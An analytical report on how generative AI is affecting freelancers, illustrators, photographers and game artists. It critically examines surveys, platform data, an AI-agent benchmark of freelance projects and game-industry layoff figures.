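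These percentages measure how well a profile predicts demand. They are modest and don't translate into dollars. Siddiq and Zhang also had to use profiles and rates from March 2026, so they could not see which freelancers had cut prices or closed their accounts by then. But the direction of the result matches Hui and colleagues' finding about top-rated freelancers. Ten years of good reviews are worth less to a client who thinks that anyone with ChatGPT can write an acceptable article.

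Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman (a pseudonym), a graphic designer who uses AI, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes 15 minutes at most, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

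Of the 16 freelancers who saw AI replacing people, 11 thought it would replace others: beginners, people doing basic tasks such as banners and simple logos, or people in other trades. A web developer thought graphic designers and writers were in trouble but web work was safe. Hasan calls the freelancers' position an adoption bind. Each adopts AI to stay ahead of those it will replace, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls for everyone.

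Israt Jahan, who does social media marketing, said that when she asks clients why they offer less than her rate, they tell her, "I can do this with AI, too." Her fee can fall even if the client never uses the tool or is wrong about what it can do. This devalues her skill without displacing her, and it would not show up in a count of postings.

The freelancers also named causes other than AI. Sajjad Hossain remembered an unwritten rule among designers he knew against making a logo for less than five dollars. Now they charge one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva.

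Only three of the 30 interviewees directly mentioned pressure on prices, and 25 were students, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. No one said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The bind is Hasan's interpretation of the interviews, which he presents as a proposition to test.

Some clients now do the first part of a job with AI and hire a person for the rest. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer in Hasan's study, said that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a program this way and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. That work ought to pay well. But *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), a position paper that draws on an unfinished interview study, reports that clients hire freelancers to correct AI output and pay less than they once paid for original work. Both accounts may be true, but of different trades. A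 client can see that a program doesn't run, but may not notice what is wrong with a fluent article, and so may see little reason to pay much for fixing it.

Changing trades may not help either. Hossain left graphic design for academic writing because AI had taken so much of the basic design work.

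## Illustrators and photographers

Few professional illustrators seem to depend on sites like Upwork. Illustratoren Organisation's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025) reports a German trade association's survey of 856 illustrators. Of these, 96 per cent deal directly with clients, 18 per cent work through advertising or design agencies, and 11 per cent work through an agent. Most clients come through personal contacts or the illustrator's own website. Counts of job postings miss nearly all of this work. Payroll records miss it too, because only 1 per cent of respondents are employees. Most of the evidence on illustrators' losses therefore comes from their own reports.

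### How clients buy pictures

A client who commissions an illustration usually pays for the work of making it and for a licence that sets out where it may appear and for how long. A magazine that prints a drawing once pays less than a bank that puts it on posters for two years, even if the drawing took the same ten hours. The illustrator normally keeps the copyright and can license the picture again to someone else, unless the client negotiates a buyout, a single payment that covers every use. In the German survey, 91 per cent of illustrators negotiate over usage rights or the fee for them, and 31 per cent are often or very often asked for a buyout at no extra charge.

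Some illustrators and many photographers charge for their time instead. Scott's *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common* describes a survey of 380 illustrators in which those who felt fairly paid charged £450 a day. It also reports a shift towards project fees with clear licensing terms. In Germany, hourly rates range from €46 for children's books, the most common field, to €173 for graphic recording (drawing a summary of a meeting as it happens).

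Photographers can keep earning money from a picture long after the job is finished if they license it to others. Brian Frank, a Californian photographer who has worked for the Wall Street Journal since 2008, has routinely licensed pictures from that work for $3,000 to $5,000, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. If a later buyer generates a picture instead of licensing one, the photographer loses income but no work, so the loss would not show up in a count of jobs or hours.

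Generative AI can probably replace stock pictures most easily, because clients choose them from an online library, need only a general subject such as a tired woman at a laptop, and don't ask for changes. Cheap commissions for similar pictures, such as a blog header or a product on a white background, are probably next. PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* (2026) quotes an anonymous photographer who most fears the loss of "boring, forgettable 'functional' photography". Beginners learn the trade on such jobs, so losing them may do harm well beyond the lost fees.

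A generated image is a poor replacement when the client is paying for a record of what happened, as with news and wedding photographs. Comics and picture books need each character to look the same on every page. Early image generators did this badly, which gave illustrators some protection, but newer ones do it much better, so that protection may not last.

### The British illustrators' survey

In a 2026 survey on AI by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46 per cent of the 549 illustrators who replied said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that summarises a report in the British trade magazine The Bookseller.

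More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months, and 22 per cent of that group had lost more than half of their illustration income. The association warned against blaming AI for the whole decline, since illustrators also face a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets.

Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, over half put the loss at £2,500 or more in the past year, 40 per cent at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median loss in this group was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, which is 10 to 20 per cent of a £25,000 annual income.

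AI has also changed the commissions that illustrators still get. Clients had sent AI-generated images to 62 per cent of respondents as part of a brief or a mood board (a collection of reference pictures), and had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw one. Thirty-one per cent had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 per cent had faced requests to deliver faster. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists lost jobs to AI but also got work redrawing or refining its output.

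A client who brings an AI-generated picture has already chosen the composition, which is one of an illustrator's expert tasks. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that the illustrator's skills will lose value here, and reports of pressure on fees are consistent with that. The reports don't show whether illustrators accepted lower fees or, if they did, how much lower.

The survey's results depend partly on how the Association of Illustrators recruited respondents. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was an open link that readers could pass on. The association began the invitation by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles, and said it would use the answers for campaigning and talks with the government. It also asked illustrators whom AI had not affected to reply, but they had less reason to do so.

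This is self-selection, and even a moderate amount of it can change the result. Suppose that 30 per cent of British illustrators have lost work to AI, and that they are twice as likely to answer as the others. The share among respondents is then

(0.30 × 2) / (0.30 × 2 + 0.70) = 0.46

or 46 per cent, exactly what the association found. Nobody knows the real ratio. A larger sample would not help, because the same bias would affect every additional reply.

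The overall figure of 46 per cent also depends on the mix of respondents. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 per cent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. These rates imply that about 42 per cent of respondents were in the first group. If the true share among British illustrators is 20 per cent, the same rates would give an overall figure of 41 per cent.

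Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the rise since 2025, because it should have inflated both years' figures. An older survey also fits an upward trend. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union that also represents illustrators, got nearly 800 replies from its 12,500 members and other authors. A quarter of the illustrators who replied had lost work to AI, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). The size of the increase is uncertain because the organisations recruited their respondents in different ways. The share would also keep growing even if losses were slowing, because someone who lost a single job in 2023 can still truthfully answer yes in 2026.

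### How photographers could lose £34,900 and earn more

The Association of Photographers, another British trade body, surveyed its members in January 2026 and found that 58 per cent had lost work to generative AI. The average loss was £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier, when the share was also 58 per cent. Yet the respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

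These results can all be true partly because the £34,900 probably comes from very few people. PetaPixel reports that 20 per cent of an estimated 3,000 members replied, or about 600, but the published results fit a much smaller number. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives seven percentages to one decimal place, and all seven match whole numbers of people out of 129. For example, the 98.4 per cent who want compensation for past infringement would be 127 people, the 89.9 per cent who would refuse to license their pictures for AI training would be 116, and the 70.5 per cent who oppose full copyright for AI output would be 91.

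The totals support the same conclusion. Members licensed 628,000 commissioned images, an average of 4,800 each, which implies 131 people. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar figure shows that this must mean about £1 million. At an average loss of £34,900 each, that implies 29 people.

If this reconstruction is right, about 75 photographers said they had lost work and 29 of them put a figure on it. With so few people, one photographer who lost a £300,000 advertising campaign would raise the average loss by more than £10,000, so a handful of large losses could explain much of the increase since 2025. The illustrators' association reported how many people lost more than a given sum, which is more informative because one huge loss can't distort it.

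Fewer replies in 2026 also seem to have exaggerated the fall in licensing. The reported total fell 65 per cent, from 1.8 million images in 2025 to 628,000 in 2026. The 2025 average of 10,500 images per person implies about 171 respondents that year. Images per person fell by 54 per cent, which is still a very large drop.

Other published figures extrapolate from the survey to the whole association. PhotoWorkout multiplies the average loss of £34,900 by 3,000 members to give a total of £104.7 million. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* used the same method a year earlier to reach £43.2 million. That assumes every member lost the average amount, including the 42 per cent of respondents who had not reported losing any work. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) also counts students, agents and affiliated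 businesses among the 3,000 members. It states that income is "down by 142%", which is impossible; the reported average loss rose by 142 per cent.

Respondents could accurately report large losses to AI even while their incomes rose, because the survey asked about gross losses, meaning the work that went to AI, without subtracting any work that replaced it. For example, a photographer who earned £60,000 last year might lose £15,000 of usual work to AI this year and find £21,000 of new work. The photographer's income would rise by 10 per cent to £66,000, but the gross loss would still be £15,000.

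The effect of AI is the difference between what the photographer earned and what they would have earned without the tools, so neither number measures it. If the photographer would have done all the new work anyway, AI cost them £15,000. But the lost jobs would also have taken time. If those jobs had left no time for £12,000 of the new work, the photographer would have earned £69,000 without AI, so AI cost them only £3,000.

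The average income could also have risen because the photographers who lost most had given up the trade and no longer answered the survey.

It is also hard to tell how much lost work is due to AI, because clients who stop calling rarely explain why. One member told the association that the loss was hard to quantify, but that turnover was down by over 60 per cent, "so £50K – £100K". The member appears to attribute the whole fall to AI, though some of those clients may have cut their budgets or hired a cheaper photographer.

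Illustrators have the same difficulty. In the German survey, 63 per cent said they felt the effects of AI image generators, up from 23 per cent in 2023. But 58 per cent wanted more illustration work than they had, and the most common obstacle was a shortage of commissions, which a weak economy would also cause.

The unchanged 58 per cent is also odd because the association found only 30 per cent in September 2024, according to the article in 1854 Photography. The share nearly doubled in a few months and then stayed the same for a year, which may reflect who replied more than what happened in the market. But if the respondents were similar in both years, the photographers AI had already affected were losing more, while few others were newly affected.

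### Why the Japanese figure is lower

The Freelance League of Japan surveyed nearly 25,000 manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers online. About 12 per cent said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. That is about a quarter of the figure for British illustrators and a fifth of the figure for photographers.

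Much of the gap comes from the questions, as the table shows.

| Survey | Replies | What the respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 | Had lost work because a client used AI | 46% |
| Association of Photographers, 2026 | Stated as about 600, probably nearer 130 | Had lost work to AI | 58% |
| Illustratoren Organisation, 2025 | 856 | Felt the effects of AI image generators | 63% |
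| Freelance League of Japan | Nearly 25,000 | Income fell by at least a tenth in a year because of AI | 12% |

The Japanese figure combines 9.3 per cent who lost between 10 and 50 per cent of their income and 2.7 per cent who lost more than half. An illustrator who lost one small commission, or replaced a lost client with another, would count towards the British figure but not the Japanese one.

If a British illustrator earns £25,000 a year, a tenth of that is £2,500. Just over half of those who could estimate their loss had lost at least that much. If the other illustrators who lost work lost similar amounts, about a quarter of all British respondents would have lost at least a tenth of a year's income. By this rough estimate, the gap would shrink from nearly fourfold to about twofold, and any work that replaced the lost jobs would narrow it further.

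The remaining difference could have several causes. A survey that reaches 25,000 people probably includes more who have no grievance, although this one was also voluntary. It covered occupations besides illustration, some of which may face less competition from AI. Japanese clients may also have adopted the tools more slowly, but these figures can't show whether they did.

The kinds of harm were similar in both countries. Japanese respondents who had lost income described lower fees, shorter deadlines and clients who required them to use AI, and some had lost contracts.

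Full-time illustrators may be doing better than these surveys suggest. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reports on another survey, which found that their median earnings were rising in the United States and Britain. But that figure excludes people who have slipped into part-time work or left, and their losses could be heavy.

### Who decides to use AI

Illustrators seldom generate pictures for their work. In Germany, 44 per cent use generative AI, but only 7 per cent use it to make images, and none said that they produce their final work mainly with it. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, found that 88 per cent of their respondents never use image generators in their work. Yet 45 per cent encounter AI-generated images at work every day, which come from clients and managers.

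Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at an industry convention or through artists they trusted. They recruited the other 343 through social media and asked each for a portfolio or similar evidence before sending a personal survey link. Three quarters of the artists made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

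Roughly a third of the artists said their clients or superiors encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third gave neither answer. Some in the last group had clients of both kinds. One illustrator's publishing clients forbade AI, while advertising clients were more relaxed about it.

The artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or dealt with clients directly. Their clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation, and many conventions where artists sell their work ban AI art. Employers encouraged AI more often than clients did, because they expected the tools to save time. One respondent's former boss told staff that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", even though every department that tried it had found it did some things much worse.

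An employed artist may have to adopt generative AI to keep the job, while a freelancer can refuse it and look for clients who feel the same way. Some survey respondents had done this, and one illustrator said that the spread of AI images had brought in more customers. Refusing works only as long as enough clients will pay for human work, and a freelancer gets no notice period or severance pay if they won't. Employment didn't protect everyone either, and one art director wrote of being fired.

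Fifty-four per cent of the artists said AI had reduced their income and 43 per cent reported no effect, but 90 per cent said it had negatively affected their opportunities to earn. Artists with steady clients may have fewer opportunities but not yet have lost income, or the answers about opportunities may partly reflect fear. Sixty-five per cent had seen no change in deadlines and 33 per cent had less time, which is close to the 27 per cent of British illustrators whose clients had asked for faster delivery.

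Checking portfolios kept out impostors but could not make the sample representative. Jiang and colleagues point out that they presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong and negative views. Almost all respondents (99 per cent) disliked generative AI. The lead author, a professional illustrator, recruited participants through personal contacts. The study is better evidence of how AI enters artists' work than of how many artists have lost income.

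### What artists did on Pixiv

Records of what artists do avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to remember a loss or decide what caused it. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses records from Pixiv, a large Japanese website where artists post anime- and manga-style drawings, to study what happened to posts after a prominent image generator launched.

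They focused on artists who were active before the launch and did not take up AI as their main tool, which was most of them. The result therefore excludes newcomers and artists who had switched to generating pictures.

After the launch, the illustrators among these artists uploaded significantly fewer posts, while comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a comic's need for a consistent style from one image to the next. The comparison also helps rule out other explanations, such as Pixiv losing popularity or artists finding other things to do after the pandemic, because these should have led comic artists to cut back as well.

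Kim and colleagues then compared illustrators with one another. Much of the art on Pixiv shows characters from games, films and series such as Pokémon, and AI images flooded some of these franchises much more than others. Illustrators who drew characters from the most heavily flooded franchises cut their uploads the most, as one would expect if AI images were driving people out.

Fading popularity could also explain why human artists drew a franchise less. People who generate images probably choose popular franchises. If AI images of a franchise surged at its peak, human artists might have drawn it less a year later anyway. The comparison with comic artists helps rule this out only if they draw the same franchises.

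Part of the damage could come from lost attention. After the launch, illustrations received fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. An artist who posts to attract buyers or paying supporters benefits less from each picture when fewer people notice it.

The artists more exposed to AI images also began to avoid the tags common on those images and spread their work over more franchises. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging, since an artist who draws five franchises suffers less when AI images flood one of them. Copywriters and translators on freelance sites similarly tried new categories of work. Drawing more franchises may put off followers who came for one particular character.

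An earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), also examined Pixiv and found established creators as active as before. The number of new creators who posted human-made art fell slightly, from 69,326 in the first months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023, and recovered after the site tightened its rules on AI images. Comparison groups matter because overall activity can stay level even if illustrators post less, as long as comic artists or people who use AI post more.

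*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) found the opposite for established artists. It divided artists on ArtStation and DeviantArt into "seniors", who had posted before January 2022, and "juniors", who started posting later. Uploads by seniors fell and uploads by juniors rose. But ordinary turnover would probably have caused both changes without AI, since every newcomer counts as a junior. Kim and colleagues also followed established artists, but the same turnover affected the comic artists in their study.

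Fewer uploads to Pixiv don't necessarily mean lost income. Many people who post there draw for pleasure and earn nothing from it. Those who do earn money may get it from commissions, supporters or printed books, which an upload count doesn't measure. An illustrator could post less because they are busy with paid work, or keep posting as often as before while getting fewer commissions.

Artists may also hold pictures back to keep AI companies from training on them. British photographers showed an average of 9,000 images each on their own websites in 2026, down from 14,000 a year earlier. Their association thought the most likely reason was fear of scraping, the automated copying of images from the web. Taking pictures offline for this reason doesn't mean a photographer has lost a client, but it leaves future clients with less to find.

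## 3D modellers and game artists

An illustration only has to look right, but a 3D model for a game also has to look right from behind, bend at the elbow without tearing, and be simple enough for a console to redraw it dozens of times a second. Anyone can judge how a model looks, but checking the rest requires opening the file in specialist software. 3D artists therefore have some protection from generative AI that illustrators lack, though how much depends on which part of the work they do.

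### Making one character

At a large studio, several specialists may work in turn on one character, such as a blacksmith for a fantasy village, while at a small studio a single artist may do everything.

To design a character, a concept artist draws rough sketches and then views from the front, side and back. Image generators do the rough sketches well, because these only have to suggest a look and the studio will discard most of them. The generators are less reliable for the final views, which have to match in details as small as buckles.

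A modeller then builds the mesh, a surface made of thousands or millions of small flat polygons joined at their edges. Generators can now turn a picture or a written description into a mesh within minutes. But a single picture doesn't show the blacksmith's back, so the generator fills in a plausible one that may not match the design.

Artists next clean up the mesh's structure, a step called retopology. They rebuild the surface with far fewer polygons, arranged in loops around the eyes, mouth and joints so that it bends properly. Generated meshes tend to be dense and irregular, which hardly matters for a rock, but badly placed polygons will make a face crumple when it smiles.

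Unwrapping means cutting a model's surface along seams and laying it flat, like orange peel, so that an image can cover it. Software could do this passably before generative AI, though artists often move the seams to where players won't notice them.

The flat images, called textures, record colour, shininess and fine relief. Generators make them quickly but sometimes paint shadows and highlights into the colour, so the blacksmith looks sunlit even in a cellar.

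Rigging gives the mesh a skeleton of joints and sets how strongly each joint moves the surface around it. Automatic tools handle an ordinary human body fairly well. On a blacksmith character, the face, beard and leather apron need more work by hand.

Finally, someone places him in the game engine, the software that runs the game. They set his size and materials, add the invisible shape that stops players walking through him, make simpler versions for when he is far away, and test everything. An AI coding tool can write scripts for some of this, but much of the work depends on the particular game.

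The hours below are invented to show how the savings add up. Real times range from an afternoon for a rock to months for a lead character.

| Step | Hours by hand | Hours with generators | What the artist still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 | 3 | Choose and correct the design |
| Mesh | 20 | 3 | Fix the back, hands and small details |
| Clean-up of the structure | 10 | 12 | Almost all of it, starting from a messier mesh |
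| Unwrapping | 5 | 3 | Move the seams |
| Texturing | 15 | 8 | Remove painted-in light, match other characters |
| Rigging | 12 | 8 | Face, beard and apron |
| Placing in the engine | 8 | 8 | Set-up and testing |
| Total | 80 | 45 | |

The mesh takes 85 per cent less time, but the whole character takes only 44 per cent less. At $30 an hour, the labour cost per character falls from $2,400 to $1,350. Artists' total hours would fall by a quarter if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rise by a third if it is 1.5, according to the formula used earlier for book covers.

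The average also obscures differences between jobs. Concept artists mostly do the work in the first row, where two thirds of the hours disappear, while riggers keep two thirds of their work and may get more of it if the studio makes more characters. A generator can do most of the work on a simple object such as a background barrel, because it needs no rig and nobody will look closely at its polygons.

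### Can AI deliver the finished file?

A client who hires a freelance modeller pays for a finished file, so time saved on single steps is weak evidence of whether the client could do without the freelancer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by giving real freelance projects to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves. The researchers come mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI.

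The researchers started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped any that need physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client, or whose results take time to judge. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many such projects. They hired 358 experienced freelancers and paid them an average of $41 for samples of past work. Most of the final 240 projects came from these freelancers and the rest from other professionals. The projects cover 23 categories, including 3D modelling, game art, architecture, video, illustration and graphic design.

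Each project consists of the brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the result they delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Three human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

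Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The researchers' other checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every result that had passed, and two of them judged 50 random comparisons again and found none that had been wrongly failed.

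The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the Center's results to July 2026. The later scores all match whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects passed |
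|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise up to July came from giving the agents more time, better tools and feedback. At launch, the agents that worked on a virtual desktop had an hour per project by default. By July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one and more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D program Blender. A second agent also criticised each result so that the first could revise it.

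None of these publications gives pass rates by type of work, so nobody outside the project can say whether the rate for 3D modelling is above or below average. The descriptions give some idea. At launch, the agents' few successes were mostly in sound editing, advertisements and logos, reports, and code for interactive charts. They did badly where they had to check their own work by looking at it, as in architecture and game development. One common fault was a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next.

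One of the July examples is a jeweller's project in which the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5 did far better than earlier systems, but the Center for AI Safety still judged its ring unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased, even though a builder could not have worked from the model.

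The researchers tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, but it also couldn't reliably operate the software well enough to check a 3D file properly. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

Fable 5.2 is much stronger than the systems in these examples, so some of the weaknesses may already be gone.

### Why 41 per cent of projects is not 41 per cent of jobs

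The index leaves out much of what a studio artist does in a week. The blacksmith character wouldn't qualify if the art director wanted to discuss three rounds of changes, or if the character had to match forty others that a team was making at the same time.

The 240 projects also differ in value. The six that Manus completed at launch were cheap jobs, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2 per cent of the money, half its pass rate. Agents may no longer be limited to cheap jobs. The Center for AI Safety found in July that they did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the length of a job does not protect it from automation. A model can take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours, while agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as playtesting a real-time game.

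A pass rate also doesn't say whether using the agent saves money. Suppose a client lets an agent try first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the freelancer charges P, and one attempt costs c including the time to check it, the client spends c + (1 − p)P on average. That is less than P only if

c < p × P

With p at 0.413, trying the agent first saves money on average if the attempt and the checking together cost less than $83 on a $200 project, or less than $261 on a $633 project. In the July tests, the researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, though many attempts will have cost less. At the full $150, a client with a $200 job should hire the freelancer without trying the agent, even at Fable 5.2's pass rate. This will change quickly if computing gets cheaper.

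Checking may be the larger cost. The evaluators took 11 minutes on average at launch, when many failures were obvious, and they had the professional's version to compare with. Real clients have no such version, and many of them couldn't tell a good mesh from a bad one, so they may not discover a problem until an animator reports it.

All this suggests that fewer than 41 per cent of such jobs will disappear, but there are also reasons to expect greater losses. A result slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure under the index, but a client may accept it at a tenth of the price. And if an artist can repair a failed attempt in a third of the time the job would otherwise take, two thirds of the paid hours are lost even though the job remains.

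Results from ordinary office work are another reason not to read too much into one score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### A forecast for 2026

The index measures what AI can do, and managers have long expected to act on it. *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report by the consulting firm CVL Economics, forecast that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild, a union, and three other groups that support artists commissioned the report.

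CVL surveyed 300 managers and executives in November and December 2023. It asked whether they expected AI to consolidate or replace job titles in their division over the next three years, and which occupations and what percentage of jobs this would affect. It turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry and combined the scores with official employment figures, growth projections, lists of skills and job advertisements. The report doesn't give the formula, so readers can't recalculate the result.

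CVL publishes estimates for three groups of industries, and subtracting them from the total leaves a remainder that must be newspapers, magazines and books.

| Industry | Managers surveyed | Jobs in 2023 | Share disrupted by 2026 | Jobs disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television, animation and broadcasting | 150 | 555,000 | 21.4% | 118,500 |
| Gaming, with streaming and social networks | 60 | 390,500 | 13.4% | 52,400 |
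| Music and sound recording | 60 | 21,300 | 8.4% | 1,800 |
| Publishing (by subtraction) | 30 | about 300,000 | about 10% | 31,100 |
| All | 300 | about 1.27 million | 16.1% | 203,800 |

The opinions of 60 people determine much of the estimate for gaming, and 15 of them worked in streaming, social networks and similar businesses.

The claim about 3D modellers is based on equally small numbers of managers. About a third of the film, television and animation managers, roughly 50 people, predicted displacement for 3D modellers. In gaming, only about a fifth, roughly 12 people, named 3D artists. Managers who named an occupation were not predicting that all its jobs would disappear. According to the same report, 3D modelling jobs had grown by 25 per cent between 2017 and 2022.

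One implausible answer casts doubt on the rest of the survey. Three quarters of the managers said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. Yet only 25 per cent had an AI programme in place, and another 47 per cent were planning one or just starting. Even if all of those firms had already cut or merged jobs, they would account for only 72 per cent. Staff at other firms may have used ChatGPT informally, but that probably hadn't changed so many jobs a year after its release. Some managers may have reported what they expected to happen.

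A job counted as "disrupted" if AI would affect enough of its tasks for the employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. A studio that merges its modelling and texturing posts under one title has consolidated jobs, even if nobody leaves. CVL Economics acknowledges in its conclusion that 204,000 disrupted jobs would not necessarily mean 204,000 losses, though elsewhere it calls the same jobs "displaced". The estimate covers only existing payroll jobs, so it leaves out freelancers, who may be hit harder, and any new jobs that AI creates, though 94 per cent of the managers expected some.

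The forecast's three years are almost over, but it is so loose that it could hardly turn out wrong, and no statistic measures how many jobs have been consolidated. A narrower question is how many people have lost work to AI. National employment figures can help answer it for film and television, but for games the best available evidence is workers' own reports.

### What game workers use AI for

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event in San Francisco, surveys people across the industry. Its *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January 2026, drew on more than 2,300 replies. Thirty-six per cent of respondents used generative AI in their work. Of those users, 81 per cent used it for research and brainstorming, 47 per cent for emails and other daily tasks, and 47 per cent for help with code. Only 19 per cent used it to generate assets such as models, textures and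 images.

That is about 7 per cent of all respondents (0.36 × 0.19). Another 35 per cent of users, or 13 per cent of all respondents, used AI to make prototypes, which may include rough art that no player will see.

These figures seem inconsistent with CVL's survey, in which nearly 90 per cent of gaming firms had adopted generative AI or were adopting it by the end of 2023. But a firm counts as an adopter if one department has a pilot project. In the GDC survey, upper management also used the tools more than people in less senior roles (47 per cent compared with 29 per cent). Use was lower at game studios (30 per cent) than at publishers, support companies and marketing firms (58 per cent).

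GDC surveyed the industry again later in the year and found that AI use had risen to 40 per cent by November. 林 (2026), in *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI*, reports that 27 per cent of developers at the largest studios felt encouraged or pressed to use AI, compared with 9 per cent at independent studios. The article gives the sample as over 2,300, the same figure as in January, but IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026) gives it as over 2,600.

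Opinion has turned against the tools even as use has grown. In January, 52 per cent of respondents thought generative AI was bad for the industry, and by November 55 per cent did. The overall share had been 18 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025, but GDC changed its questions and widened its sample for 2026 and warns against comparing years. Artists were the most hostile group in January, at 64 per cent.

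### Layoffs and their causes

Game companies have cut many jobs. In the January survey, 28 per cent of respondents had lost a job in a layoff in the previous two years. In November the figure was 34 per cent, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. People who have lost a job may be more likely to answer such surveys, but even half that rate would be severe.

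AI was near the bottom of the reasons employers gave for layoffs. GDC asked people affected by layoffs in the past year to name up to three. Restructuring came first, at 43 per cent, followed by budget cuts and market conditions (38 per cent each), cancelled projects (32 per cent) and a change of strategy (31 per cent). Six per cent named automation or AI, the same share as for mergers and for tariffs or rising costs.

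If employers also blamed AI for 6 per cent of layoffs in the year before, then under 2 per cent of respondents lost a job in those two years to a layoff blamed on AI (0.28 × 0.06). CVL's forecast for gaming was 13.4 per cent over three years. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to say that layoffs openly attributed to AI have been a small part of the industry's troubles.

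The reasons employers give for layoffs are not the whole truth. "Restructuring" can cover almost anything, and a studio whose staff and players dislike AI has good reason not to mention it. The same studio might exaggerate how much AI has saved when talking to investors. In more than 1,200 written answers, workers attributed the layoffs to the adoption of AI tools, mismanagement, greed, unrealistic expectations and tariffs. A programmer in India blamed company leaders who had bought other firms as if the pandemic boom would last.

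Layoff rates across occupations are also evidence against AI art as a main cause. Game designers and writers had the highest layoff rate in the past year, at 20 per cent. If image and 3D generators were driving the cuts, artists should have had the highest rate. Language models might threaten the writers' jobs, but GDC doesn't report writers separately from designers.

It is hard to show that a studio cut its art team because of AI. 林, citing SlashGear, mentions three companies. Activision Blizzard brought in AI development tools after reducing its staff. Epic Games, also after layoffs, reportedly planned to build AI-assisted programming into the next generation of Unreal Engine. Players called for a boycott of the South Korean publisher Krafton over reports that it was replacing people with AI.

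In the first two cases AI followed the layoffs, which doesn't show that it caused them. To judge that, we need to know whether the work continued. If a studio cancels the fantasy game, the modeller who would have made the blacksmith loses the job because of the cancellation. If the game goes ahead and an art director generates the blacksmith with AI, AI has displaced the modeller. We can't tell from the brief accounts of these companies which artists left or who now does their work.

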